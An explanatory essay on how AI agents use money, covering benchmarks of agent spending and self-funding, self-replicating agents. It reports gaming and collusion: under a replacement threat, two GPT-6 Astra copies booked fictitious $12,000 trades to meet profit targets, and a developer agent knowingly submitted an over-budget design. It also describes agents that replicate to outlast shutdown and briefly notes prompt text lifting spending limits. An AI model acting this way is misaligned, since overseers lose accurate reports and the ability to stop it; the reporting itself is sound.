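Southworth's model predicts that a household that spends more on food than it gets in benefits will treat the benefits as cash. Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, tested this with records of purchases by nearly half a million regular customers of a large US grocery chain between 2006 and 2012. The records include each customer's payment method, which shows when a household began to use SNAP.

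The main analysis follows 24,456 households that went at least six months without benefits and then used them for at least six months in a row. The benefits averaged just over $200 a month. Monthly spending on eligible food rose by about $110, or 50 to 60 cents per dollar of benefits, and spending on other goods at the chain rose by about $5.

The same households spent cash very differently. When petrol prices rose in 2007, the quarter of households that bought the most petrol paid almost $100 a month more for it, but they didn't noticeably cut back on food. Hastings and Shapiro estimate that an extra dollar in cash adds at most ten cents to food spending. The gap between benefits and cash remained even among households that had already been spending more on food than their benefits would cover, for which the model predicts no gap.

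A household may join SNAP because somebody lost a job or had a baby, which could itself change what it spends on food. Hastings and Shapiro therefore also studied the six-month intervals at which households often leave the programme, because they must prove again that they are eligible, and the benefit increases that new laws brought in 2008 and 2009. In both cases, food spending again changed by between 50 and 60 cents per dollar of benefits. Households might also have moved their grocery shopping to this chain when they joined SNAP. To explain the result, the chain's share of their food shopping would have had to rise by about 15 percentage points, but national data on shoppers suggest it rose by about one point.

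Earlier studies found smaller effects. In trials in the early 1990s, the government paid some households their food stamps in cash. Fraker, Martini and Ohls (1995) estimated that this reduced food spending by 18 to 28 cents for each dollar converted. Hoynes and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Schanzenbach in which the whole difference came from households that wanted to spend less on food than their stamps were worth, as Southworth's model predicts. But Wilde and Ranney concluded in *The Distinct Impact Of Food Stamps On Food Spending* that the evidence contradicts the model.

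More recent data support Hastings and Shapiro. Digital Government Hub's *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?* summarises a study of extra benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic, which also found that about half of each additional dollar went to food at home. The size of the effect is still disputed, but many people seem to treat food benefits as food money when they have no financial reason to.

Richard Thaler called this kind of behaviour mental accounting. His 1985 article, *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, begins with two couples who receive $300 from an airline that lost the salmon they had caught on a fishing trip. They spend $225 of it on a dinner, more than they have ever spent at a restaurant. Thaler argues that they wouldn't have done so if each couple had received a $150 rise in yearly salary, although the rise would have been worth more. Abeler and Marklein found in a field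 experiment that labelling part of a person's budget changed what they bought (*Fungibility, Labels, and Consumption*).

The sociologist Viviana Zelizer studied the same habit as a part of social life. In *The Social Meaning of Money* (1994), she describes how American families in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries kept rent, food and burial money in separate jars and envelopes. A wife's housekeeping money, a gift and a wage had different proper uses, even when the coins were identical. Zelizer calls this earmarking and doesn't regard it as a mistake. A family that spends a grandmother's birthday gift on the gas bill loses the meaning of the gift, even if its accounts balance.

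### Limits in the wallet and limits in the spender

Even if people don't treat money as fully fungible, they aren't in the same position as an agent with a restricted budget. SNAP illustrates the difference because it involves two separate limits. The card pays only for groceries, and the household can't change that. The household also tends to spend more on food than it would if it received cash, but it could drop that habit.

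In Hastings and Shapiro's model, a household would give up 0.84% of a month's consumption to avoid the discomfort of moving its food spending $100 away from the level it regards as normal. The food figures they cite suggest that SNAP households spent an average of about $2,100 a month, so avoiding the discomfort is worth about $18. Many households would accept that cost if the car broke down, just as a family can empty the rent jar to pay a doctor. But an agent can't pay for an H100 with a token that works only at Exa, however urgent the task.

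Agents face outside limits, since ordinary code checks the caps, mandates and tokens. They may also have something like the household's habit. A developer can write "spend about $6 on search" in an agent's instructions and leave its wallet unrestricted. An agent that reads this literally might stop after 857 references, though it has the money to check the rest, while another might treat the figure as a rough guide. Language models also learn from a lot of text by people who budget in envelopes, so they could have picked up some mental accounting without any instruction. The strength of this habit could differ between models, and further training could change it.

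A user can lift a $6 spending limit in the agent's instructions with one sentence, but an attacker who gets text in front of the agent may be able to do the same. A limit enforced by the wallet protects against both attackers and the agent's own poor judgement, but it also blocks the rare purchase that would have kept the task from failing.

Money is imperfectly fungible for people mostly because of how they choose to use it, and they can redirect it when they have a strong enough reason. For an agent's budget to be as good as money is for a person, the agent would need the same ability, but it wouldn't have to treat every dollar as interchangeable. An unrestricted wallet with a guideline in the agent's instructions meets this standard, while a token for one seller meets it only if that seller happens to offer what the agent turns out to need.

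### The Soviet enterprise and the fixed tool list

Soviet enterprises had even less choice than the holder of a food voucher, who can decide which food to buy. They could pay only for what the plan assigned to them. According to Garvy, a ministry specified the types and sources of an enterprise's inputs, and who would receive its output and at what price.

Planners wanted to limit the power of money. *Command Economy*, an encyclopedia entry, describes money as a "generalized command over goods and services", and such command would have let enterprises direct resources to purposes outside the plan. The planners rationed inputs physically and used payments mainly to monitor enterprises. Garvy explains that bank records revealed deviations from the plan early and gave the only overall daily check on the economy.

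Many agents work under a similar arrangement. Suppose a developer gives an agent a search engine, a code interpreter and one language model, and $10 to spend on them. The agent can't add a fourth tool, so another $100 would buy only more of the same three. The budget serves mainly to measure how much each task uses and to stop a task that has gone wrong. If the agent needs a legal database, it has to ask the developer for access, much as a factory had to ask its ministry for an allocation of steel.

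The comparison is limited because Soviet enterprises often couldn't get even the goods the plan had assigned them, whereas an agent's search engine almost always works and a developer can add a tool in minutes. But a developer who fixes the list of tools in advance has a small version of the planners' information problem. *Command Economy* notes that plans were often late, rigid and short of detail, so enterprises frequently had to act without authorisation to meet them. A fixed list works well for tasks the developer has seen many times but badly for ones nobody anticipated.

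The Soviet case also suggests that an agent with fixed tools would have more reason to want permissions than dollars. A factory manager gained more from a larger allocation, or from a friend at the ministry, than from a larger bank balance. Households, which did use cash, worked less for money because there was too little to buy, according to *Monetary System, Soviet*. A restriction on money is hard to maintain once its holders find somewhere to exchange it. In the 1980s, Soviet enterprises found ways to turn their bank balances into cash, which helped bring the system down.

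### Budgets that expire and balances that last

A restricted budget is closer to cash if the unused part carries over. Mittelhammer and West (1975), in *Food Stamp Participation Among Low-Income Households*, noticed this in the early food stamp programme, when households paid part of the cost of their stamps. A family of four with $300 a month could buy $112 of stamps for $82, or a quarter, half or three quarters of that amount at a proportional price. The stamps didn't expire, so a family that wanted less food than the full allotment could buy more stamps than it needed in one month and fewer in the next. Being able to save stamps weakened the restriction, so the programme did less to push families towards spending extra on food.

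The same thing can happen with the agent's $10 budget. Suppose it receives $6 for search and $4 in unrestricted money for every task, and both carry over. It sorts half of the documents in the first job and has $5.65 of search money left. Its next four jobs each involve checking 1,000 references. Each time, the leftover search money covers $1 that the agent would otherwise have taken from its unrestricted money, so by the end it has saved $4. When another batch of documents arrives, it has $8 for the chip and can pay for both hours.

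Without carry-over, the agent would fail to finish every batch of documents. With carry-over, the restriction matters only if the agent needs less than $6 of search on average over many tasks, or if an expensive task comes before it has had time to build a reserve, since it can't borrow.

Expiry also affects how carefully an agent spends unrestricted money. If the agent starts with $10 in cash, it has $1.75 left after sorting all the documents. If that money expires with the task, the agent may as well spend it on 250 more searches. If the money carries over, those searches have to be worth more than checking 175 references in a later job. Even then, the agent has a reason to save only if later results matter to it, which depends on its instructions and on whether its training rewarded saving.

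People who manage expiring budgets tend to rush to spend them before the deadline. US federal agencies generally lose any money they haven't committed by the end of the fiscal year. The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found in 2017 that agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the year as in an average week, and that the technology projects they bought that week received much lower quality ratings.

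An agent's incentive to spend its budget also depends on whether it cares who keeps the leftover money. Money left over from an AWS payment session still belongs to the user, so an agent that counts its user's costs as its own will leave it unspent. An agent that cares only about its score on the current task has the same incentive to spend as a federal office near the end of the fiscal year, when unspent funds expire.

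### Which credentials come close to cash?

Whether a restricted budget is as good as money depends on the task as much as on the credential. If a user wants a particular lamp for $60, a token that can buy only that lamp is as good as $60 in cash, and safer. The restriction becomes a disadvantage when the agent only learns what it needs during the task.

| Credential | Close to cash for | Falls short for |
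|---|---|---|
| Funded x402 wallet without extra limits | Searches, data, browsers and inference, over many tasks | Goods from sellers that don't accept its stablecoin |
| AWS payment session | Digital purchases within one sitting | Long projects, and saving for later tasks |
| Token for one marketplace | Tasks that the marketplace's catalogue covers | Anything the marketplace doesn't sell |
| Token or prepaid credit for one specialised seller | Tasks that would use up the money there anyway | Tasks whose needs nobody knows in advance |
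| AP2 mandate for listed goods | Purchases the user can describe beforehand | Open-ended research |
| ChatGPT Wallet card number | A few consumer purchases while the user is available | Hundreds of small purchases |
| Fixed tools with a spending cap | Routine work that needs only those tools | Any task that needs another tool |

A funded x402 wallet comes closest to money in how freely the agent can redirect funds or save them for later, but it works with a limited range of sellers. ChatGPT Wallet works with far more shops but needs the user's approval for each purchase.

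Requiring approval hardly reduces the value of the money for large purchases, because a few seconds of the user's time are worth very little compared with a $60 order. For the 1,000 reference searches, approving each one in five seconds would take about $28 of the user's time at $20 an hour, four times the $7 price of the searches. The user could avoid this by approving all the searches as one purchase, but the agent would then have a voucher it could spend only on search.

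## How well do agents turn money into results?

The marginal value of money to an agent is how much the best purchase it could make with one more dollar would raise its chance of finishing the task. The range of sellers and the budget's restrictions determine what the agent can buy, but it still has to pick the best purchase.

Take an agent that has to find one fact and will recognise it on sight. A web search costs $1 and finds the fact 40% of the time, while a research service costs $3 and finds it 80% of the time. (Real searches are far cheaper, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier.) If each attempt is independent of the others, these are the agent's best plans:

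| Budget | Best plan | Chance of success | Added by the last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | One search | 40% | 40 points |
| $2 | Two searches | 64% | 24 points |
| $3 | The research service | 80% | 16 points |
| $4 | One search, then the service if needed | 88% | 8 points |

An agent should switch from searches to the service at $3, because three searches all miss with a probability of 0.6³, or 21.6%, while the service misses 20% of the time. More generally, suppose one tool succeeds with probability *q* and costs as much as *n* uses of a cheaper tool that succeeds with probability *p*. The more expensive tool is the right choice when 1 − *q* is less than (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

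At $4, the order also affects the average cost. Searching first costs $2.80, because the agent then needs the service only 60% of the time. Starting with the service costs $3.20 for the same 88% chance of success.

Independence is a generous assumption, since a second search for the same thing often returns the same pages. If repeating a search never helped, the second dollar would add nothing and the third would add 40 percentage points. An agent with $3 that searched first would stay at 40%, because it could no longer afford the service.

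If unspent money has other uses, a purchase also has to be worth its price. If the user values the fact at $2, a 40% chance of finding it is worth $0.80, so the agent shouldn't buy even the $1 search.

Spending more on the model brings similar diminishing returns. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks for agents, reports an average cost per run of $0.014 with GPT-6 Luna, $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra. Moving from Luna to Sol adds 35 to 43 points to the score, depending on the measure, for about 18 cents more per run. Moving from Sol to Astra adds about one point for another 91 cents. The cost also depends on the software around the model, and a run with Astra was $0.60 in one setup and $1.94 in another.

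### Tasks with a price list

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave agents 304 tasks in *EcoAgent-Bench*, each with a budget and a price list in invented units. A keyword search of local files costs 18, reading a document 22, a web search 70, a deep-research tool 260 and asking a human 520. In 115 of the tasks, the agent needs deep research to find the answer. In another 72, a cheap search is enough. A further 107 require a choice between a cheap model and one that costs eight times as much. The last ten have no answer, so the agent should stop after a brief search.

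An agent can score well on such a collection without any judgement. One simple program always bought deep research and was given the answer whenever its purchases uncovered it. It succeeded within budget on 76% of all tasks, but on only 12% of those where the agent should save. Wu, Gong and colleagues therefore also report the lower of an agent's results on two groups of tasks, one that mostly involves decisions to upgrade and one that rewards saving. By this measure, Claude Sonnet got 7.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.1% and GPT-5.4 only 3.6%.

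Sonnet exceeded the budget on 74% of the tasks that a cheap search could solve, and Gemini on 99%. GPT-5.4 often failed in the opposite way, by giving up or answering from memory. In one task, it had a budget of 480 to find which comics brand a song on a 1977 album mentions. It spent 228 on local and web searches, then stopped without an answer. The deep-research tool would have found the answer (Marvel), but it cost slightly more than the remaining 252.

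Larger budgets hardly helped. Reaching an answer through deep research costs about 322 in total, so Wu, Gong and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 budgets of 202, 370 and 644 on the 115 tasks that need it. The agent bought deep research on none, one and three of those tasks, respectively. On the 72 easy tasks, Gemini used deep research 1.4% of the time at the two smaller budgets and 19.4% at the largest, although a cheap search was always enough.

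Claude Opus 4.8 did much better inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 54% on the first group and 96% on the second. But that version of the test used a different price list and didn't record which priced actions the agent chose, so the result shows that Opus 4.8 could solve more of the tasks but doesn't show that it spent well.

### Hard limits and a planner

An agent that has been told its budget may still exceed it. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) added prices to StableToolBench, an existing test of tool use. Each of the 765 tasks came with a budget of 50 units and about 20 tools, each priced at random between 5 and 50 units. An answer counted only if the agent stayed within the budget.

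The researchers compared agents that saw no prices, agents that saw prices and their own running total, and agents under programs that block unaffordable purchases. One of these programs, the researchers' own INTENT, also plans ahead. When the agent proposes a purchase, a second model simulates the rest of the agent's plan as if every tool worked. INTENT then divides each tool's price by its estimated chance of giving the agent what it needs, because an agent will usually retry after a failure. A 10-unit tool that works half the time counts as 20 units. If the expected total exceeds the remaining budget, INTENT blocks the purchase and shows the agent the costly plan so it can reconsider.

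| | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-5 nano: within budget | GPT-5 nano: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prices shown | 34.5% | 19.1% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Prices and spending shown | 67.2% | 30.9% | 87.6% | 48.5% |
| Simple blocking | 100% | 44.9% | 100% | 57.2% |
| INTENT | 100% | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

Simple blocking accounts for a good part of the improvement. Planning adds almost 19 more points with either model and also saves money. GPT-4.1 mini spent an average of 43.4 units per task when it only saw the prices and 24.9 under INTENT. Agents without the planner often wasted money by retrying tools that had already failed.

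With GPT-5 nano, INTENT's planning raised its token use to 2.4 times that of the agent that saw no prices. The extra tokens are worth paying for when the agent is buying an expensive data feed, but an agent that buys half-cent searches could easily spend more on planning than it saves. The test also set prices at random, whereas in most markets a higher price is at least some evidence of quality.

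### Knowing when a tool will help

An agent can stay within its budget and still buy the wrong things. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for this in seven models with web search and a calculator. They ran each question three times: without a tool, with the tool required, and with the choice left to the model. The first two runs show whether the tool improved the answer, and the third shows whether the model used it when it would help.

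GPT-5.5 used search poorly on a set of 314 factual questions. It got 65% right without searching and 57% when it had to search. When it could choose, it searched for 49% of the questions and got 66% right. If it had searched only for the 11% of questions where searching corrected a wrong answer, it would have got 76% right.

In another test, GPT-5.5 described 500 people, products and other subjects that had come up in real conversations. It searched for 32% of them and scored 0.85 for accuracy, the same as without any searches. With the best selection of subjects, it would have searched for 39% and scored 0.94. The model made roughly the right number of searches, but for the wrong subjects. No agent could match that selection in practice, because the researchers made it after seeing the answers with and without search. GPT-5.5's answers also vary from run to run, so some of the gap is luck.

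Unneeded information can make an agent's results worse as well as cost money. Without searching, the open model GPT-OSS-120B described 150 of the 500 subjects very accurately, but searching made 48 of those descriptions worse. For example, it first described "Sky Blue" well as a colour, but after a search it wrote mostly about Coventry City, an English football club that plays in sky blue.

The models also handled prices badly. Wu, Lee and colleagues told them they had $10,000 for 500 questions and varied the price of a search. Most models searched less as the price rose but still exceeded the budget. They did even worse when they had to work out for themselves how many searches they could still afford. Ordinary code can do that calculation and enforce the limit, as AWS's payment sessions do, but it can't judge which question should get the next search.

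As a partial fix, Wu, Lee and colleagues trained a small program to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model needed help with a question. With search limited to 40% of the 500 subjects, this raised the accuracy of one Qwen model from 0.74 to 0.78 and of Google's Gemma from 0.67 to 0.71. Predicting whether a search would help was much harder, because that depends on what the search returns. Buyers of information often can't judge it before paying, and an agent has the same problem even with plenty of money.

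### Spending now to save later

Some purchases are worthwhile only if the agent uses them repeatedly. For example, writing a script that solves one kind of problem takes time and tokens, but running it again takes little of either. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gave each agent a sequence of 60 maths problems of eight types and let it write only three reusable scripts. Three of the types made up about 85% of the problems. On these sequences, an agent that waited until a type appeared a second time before writing a script would solve an average of 43.0 problems, compared with 34.6 for one that wrote a script as soon as each new type appeared.

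In an abstract version of the same choice, the agent drew coloured balls and could choose three colours to collect. Claude Opus 4.8 made only 4% of its choices on a colour's first appearance, but wrote 99% of its scripts on a type's first appearance. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 24% to 100%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini changed in the same way. The agents could plan when planning was the whole task, but stopped planning once they had a problem to solve.

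The financial loss is less clear than the inconsistency. The agents didn't know that a few types would dominate. Wang and Xu calculate that an agent with no information about how common each type is would be expected to solve 37.0 problems if it waited for a type to appear a second time before writing a script, and 36.7 if it wrote one immediately. Writing scripts early was a reasonable gamble at the start, but the agents kept doing it after seeing evidence of which types recurred. Both GPT models also ran with reasoning turned off.

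Training on the abstract game cut a small Qwen model's rate of first-sight choices there from 74% to 6%, but didn't make it wait any longer on maths problems. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) instead trains agents under many different budgets. Wang and Xu suggest having one agent decide whether a script is worth writing and another write it.

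### When to stop buying

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally states the simple stopping rule that the worked example suggests. An agent that plans at most one more purchase should make it only when the value it adds, divided by its price, is above a set threshold. A tool with a 60% chance of being useful at $3 offers 20 percentage points per dollar, so it's a worse buy than one with a 30% chance at $1, which offers 30. An agent that ranks tools only by usefulness would wrongly choose the first.

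The rule is harder to apply when a task needs several tools together, because the first few may be worth nothing without the last. In customer-service tasks for an online shop, agents with all the tools they needed succeeded 67% of the time. Removing one of those tools cut the success rate to 24%. An agent can therefore lose far more by stopping one purchase short than by buying an extra tool.

Feng and colleagues trained a program to compare stopping with the best way of continuing. The program gave the agent an average of 4.4 of the seven available tools for looking up information. The agent succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 58% when it had all seven, though the difference could be due to chance.

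On their own, agents often don't notice that a task is going badly. In one test in *BAGEN* (2026), GPT-5.2 could recommend stopping a run that it expected to fail, but it did not recommend stopping any of the 41 runs that failed. Agents can also waste extra steps. In *CLASHarness* (2026), doubling the number of steps allowed in a computer-use test raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate from 3% to 13%, but the agent used many of the extra steps to reread files and repeat commands. With the higher limit, each solved task cost $8.69.

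Agents with x402 wallets also make the simpler mistake of paying twice for the same data. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), sellers sometimes asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, and the agents did so in 52 of 108 cases. A program could prevent this by comparing each request with a list of past purchases, without judging whether the data is useful.

### What a larger allowance buys

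Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ^τ-Bench*, asked AI agents to build other agents. A developer agent receives a company's records and has to deliver a customer-service agent whose average cost per conversation stays within a budget. The smallest budgets suit cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and the largest can pay for Claude Opus 5 throughout. For comparison, an expert who knew the correct policies built reference agents with help from a model. They show what each budget can buy in skilled hands:

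| Business | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 74.6% for 0.022 credits | 83.6% for 0.061 | 94.0% for 0.30 |
| Retail | 79.8% for 0.032 | 85.8% for 0.082 | 93.3% for 0.32 |
| Telecom | 94.5% for 0.036 | 92.4% for 0.054 | 96.6% for 0.76 |
| Banking (all services) | 41.3% for 0.46 | 49.6% for 0.55 | 69.9% for 5.6 |

For the airline, each credit added between the small and medium budgets improved results about five times as much as each credit added after that. For the telecom company, where cheap models were already good enough, a budget 21 times as large added only two points. In banking, a budget 12 times as large added almost 29 points, but it also came with a choice of 22 models instead of eight, which may explain some of the gain.

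The developer agents used the same budgets much less effectively than the expert did. The best of them, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, built agents that succeeded 23.9% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the expert's. On average, the agents built by the developer agents used between 38% and 76% of the money allowed per conversation, while the expert's used 96%. The developer agents tended to choose a cheap, familiar model and spend no more time on the choice.

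Twenty-one other builds went over budget, and ten of them lost their whole score to the penalty. One developer agent saw in repeated tests that its design cost three times the budget but submitted it anyway.

Poor budgeting explains only part of the gap, because the developers also made little use of help that cost no credits. On the full banking tasks, they opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files. In tasks where developers had to ask a simulated client for some of the requirements, builds averaged 0.16 when the developer asked nothing and 0.50 when it asked at least four questions.

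### Do newer models spend better?

Newer models waste less in some ways. When shown prices, GPT-5 nano stayed within budget far more often than the older GPT-4.1 mini. In *CLASHarness*, Claude Opus 5 rarely used all 20 of its steps and gained only 1.8 points when allowed 40.

Progress in choosing what to buy is less obvious. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of four models at an intermediate stage of AllocBench that required code but didn't run it, but it did no better than the others when they had to build working scripts. *Agent Money Benchmark* (November 2026), which includes GPT-6 Luna and GLM 5.3, still found agents paying twice about half the time. EcoAgent-Bench, AllocBench and τ^τ-Bench all used models older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so their exact scores are probably out of date.

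Better information can also improve spending without a better model. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) describes a company that divides requests among several models under a fixed budget. With more accurate data on each model's quality, which cost a few dollars to collect, the best plan cost $4,386 per million requests instead of $3,109, because the company could tell which of the more expensive models were worth the price.

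### Lack of skill or lack of convertibility

Buying is easy in most of these experiments because the tools have known prices, are available immediately, and can be bought without opening an account. If an agent has enough money for the right tool and still fails, it fails because it lacks skill or information, not because its money is hard to convert. By contrast, the agent that researched battery makers couldn't rent the H100, however well it planned, because it had no Replicate account.

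Liu and colleagues' results allow a rough split between the two. With INTENT, GPT-5 nano solved 76.0% of the tasks, which was 92.6% of those solvable within the budget, so about 82% of all the tasks were solvable. The same model solved only 48.5% when it just saw the prices, so it lost about 34 points by using the money poorly. The remaining 18% of tasks could not be solved with those tools, prices and budgets. Some of them might be solvable with a larger budget or another seller, while others might not be solvable with any purchase.

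Skilled buyers also get more from each dollar. The expert's airline agent gained more than ten points from the largest budget, while the developer agents typically left much of theirs unspent. GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing when its budget for the deep-research tasks tripled, even though it could afford the tool it needed.

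## Can an agent earn money and spend it on running itself?

An agent that earns money can make its balance last longer. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to run. With $100 and no income, it can run for 100 hours. If it earns 60 cents an hour, the balance falls by only 40 cents an hour and lasts 250 hours. In general, a balance *B* lasts *B* / (*C* − *R*) hours if the agent costs *C* an hour and earns *R*. Once *R* reaches *C*, the money never runs out. The agent can save anything it earns beyond that and use it later to run a better model or a second copy of itself.

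Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, divide this kind of independence into four levels. At the first level, a sponsor pays for everything. At the second, the agent covers its own costs, but the company that hosts it can still shut it down. At the third, it copies itself to new hosts faster than anyone removes the copies. At the fourth, it also revises its own code and strategy as conditions change. They think such agents could appear soon but acknowledge that none has reached the fourth level yet.

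### Conway's Automaton

In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen announced an AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", as EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports. The program is free to download, and Conway Research's *Automaton* documents how it works.

The person who starts an Automaton, its creator, gives it a name and a first instruction. The software then generates a wallet and uses it to get an API key from Conway Cloud, the marketplace that sells servers for stablecoins. The agent can also use Conway Cloud to pay for inference from several companies' models and to register web domains. It runs in a loop in which a model reads the agent's balance and history, chooses an action, uses a tool and looks at the result. A separate program called the heartbeat checks the balance even while the agent sleeps.

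The balance also determines how freely the agent may spend. With plenty of credit, it uses the strongest models. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model, checks for work less often and drops inessential tasks. At the "critical" level, it keeps inference to a minimum and looks for income. At zero, it stops. One Conway agent wrote that it first cuts back at $1 and calls for help at ten cents. Limits like these make the last of the money last longer, but they don't restrict how an agent with $1,000 spends most of it.

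The agent can rewrite its own code, but the software logs every change and limits how often the agent can make one. The agent can't edit its "constitution" of three laws. The first forbids harm, including financial harm, even if the agent would otherwise run out of money. The second requires it to support itself through honest work that others willingly pay for, and the third forbids deception. The software can protect the file that contains these laws, but whether the agent follows them depends on the model. BestHub's *Automaton* reports that critics doubt it can really understand and obey them.

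A successful Automaton can rent another server, fund a new wallet, write a first instruction and start a child agent. The child inherits the laws but controls its own money. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer arrangements that pay them, such as a wallet they share with all the copies or a tax on each copy's surplus. Copying gives little protection against a shutdown if every copy runs on Conway Cloud, because they would all stop if it closed, however much money they had.

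*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that buys hosting with bitcoin to expand a network for distributing files. A person starts the first server, and later ones inherit its economic settings. The developers tested it on a replica of the Bitcoin network and the hosting market, so they don't yet know whether real customers would pay enough to keep the network growing.

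### What became of these agents?

Soon after the launch, Wen said that thousands of Automatons were running and that $1,000 of server credit could run out within minutes. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen had maxed out personal credit cards trying to keep up. This heavy server use is evidence that agents were spending money, but it doesn't show that they were earning any. Wen expected most agents to fail and was vague about which ones made money, saying that an agent with a profitable strategy wouldn't advertise it. Traders do keep such secrets, but the secrecy also makes it impossible to check the claim that some agents were profitable.

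Automatons also register on Base under ERC-8004, but many registrations are placeholders, so counting them wouldn't show how many automatons are still running. Xiong and colleagues found that 37% of registrations on Base had no link to a file describing the agent.

*Surviving as an AI Agent*, published by Tiphis, is a more detailed account by a Conway agent called Fortune Cat. After more than 230 hours, the agent had about $7.61 left and had started 371 short-lived worker agents, all of which had stopped. It names network problems, timeouts and lack of credit as common causes of failure. Fortune Cat says technical articles, paid tools and research work as ways to earn money, but it gives no figure for its income and ends by asking for tips. Without knowing how much its creator put in, readers can't tell whether it ever earned enough to cover an hour of its own operation.

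Other experiments have produced similar results. Build or Die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that stopped, typically because their deposits ran out, though users shut some down early. One had completed 653 cycles and had just added a newsletter sign-up box to its website. The list leaves out agents that are still running, so it doesn't show what share of agents survive.

An agent called Sami may be an exception. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that a Japanese project gave six agents $600 each. Five ran out of money, while Sami looked for paid programming jobs, sold books and was still running after five months. The story comes from a single thread on X. Even if the story is accurate, Sami could have lasted that long without earning anything if it was idle most of the time, since $600 over 150 days is 17 cents an hour.

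### The break-even point

Qu and colleagues write the condition for self-funding as

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries).

An agent's expected revenue has to cover the model, outside services, servers, payment fees and the cost of failed attempts. MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model that Fortune Cat uses by default, has a cited running cost of about $1 an hour. At that rate, an agent running around the clock needs about $24 a day, or $720 for 30 days.

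Few sellers on x402 earn close to $720 a month, the cost of running an agent at $1 an hour. The median seller on Base received $2.50 in August, which would pay for two and a half hours. Jin and colleagues found that sellers there shared $639,049 over 30 days, an average of $7.58 each. That total would have covered the costs of fewer than 900 agents. The higher of TRM Labs' estimates of agent spending through x402 averages about $120,000 a month, enough for 167 agents. At these volumes, few agents could support themselves by selling to each other through x402, so most would need people or companies as customers.

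An agent that costs $1 an hour to run and charges one cent per answer has to sell 100 answers an hour to break even. If each answer also costs half a cent to produce, it has to sell 200. In general, it has to make *C* / (*p* − *c*) sales an hour, where *C* is the hourly running cost, *p* is the price, and *c* is the extra cost of each sale.

An agent can lower its running costs by sleeping some of the time. Fortune Cat took about 160 turns in its 230 hours, so it may have cost much less than $1 an hour. An agent that worked one hour a day would need about $30 a month plus the cost of its server, still twelve times what the median seller takes in. But the median includes thousands of nearly abandoned services, and a competent seller could earn much more.

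Other agents have reportedly earned real income. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If the post is accurate and the income lasts, that would cover the $168 a week it costs to run an agent at $1 an hour. They also cite the BBC's report on Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a crypto wallet that became a "crypto millionaire". Such a sum would pay for many years of inference, but Qu and colleagues note that most projects of this type depend on a single source of income, typically joke tokens. An agent can therefore become rich without being able to earn a steady income from its work.

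Falling inference prices should reduce what an agent can charge for routine work as well as its costs, because its customers and competitors can usually buy the same inference. To keep a margin, an agent needs something its customers can't easily get from the model directly, such as unusual data or a good reputation.

### Profits in a simulated coffee trade

Business simulations give more optimistic results. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with two farms, two roasters and two retailers, each starting with $7,000 in cash. The tested model runs one roaster for 90 simulated days, while copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 run the other five firms. The researchers also tested a simple program that follows fixed rules for buying and pricing, and another that does nothing.

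| Roaster run by | Simulated net income | Real inference cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $41.90 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $116.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $155.90 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | $34.20 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | $59.70 |
| Rule-based program | $3,163 | None |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | $37.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | $2.10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | $20.10 |
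| Program that does nothing | −$2,806 | None |

Three of the eight models earned less than the rule-based program. The program's income varied a lot over its three runs (standard deviation $3,475), so its small lead over GLM and DeepSeek is weak evidence that it does better than they do. The two best models earned far more than the rest, but Sugiura and colleagues estimate that even the best earned only about half of what was possible.

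Sonnet paid the farms about $4 per kilogram of green coffee, while other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues describe its lead as largely a transfer from the farms, which have only two roasters to sell to. An agent could also fund itself by paying suppliers less, but it would have less bargaining power over suppliers with more customers.

If the simulated dollars were real, every profitable model would cover its inference costs many times over. But CoffeeBench gives the agent starting capital, a product people already want and shoppers who return every day, while a new x402 seller has to find its own customers.

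Net income also isn't the same as cash. In a separate test, the researchers threatened to replace roasters that missed a profit target. Two copies of GPT-6 Astra then each sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000, with payment due after the test ended. Each booked almost $12,000 in profit but received no cash to spend on a server. The main test revalues inventory at the end, which removes most of the gain from such trades.

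### Vending machines, simulated and real

In Vending-Bench 2, from the AI safety company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

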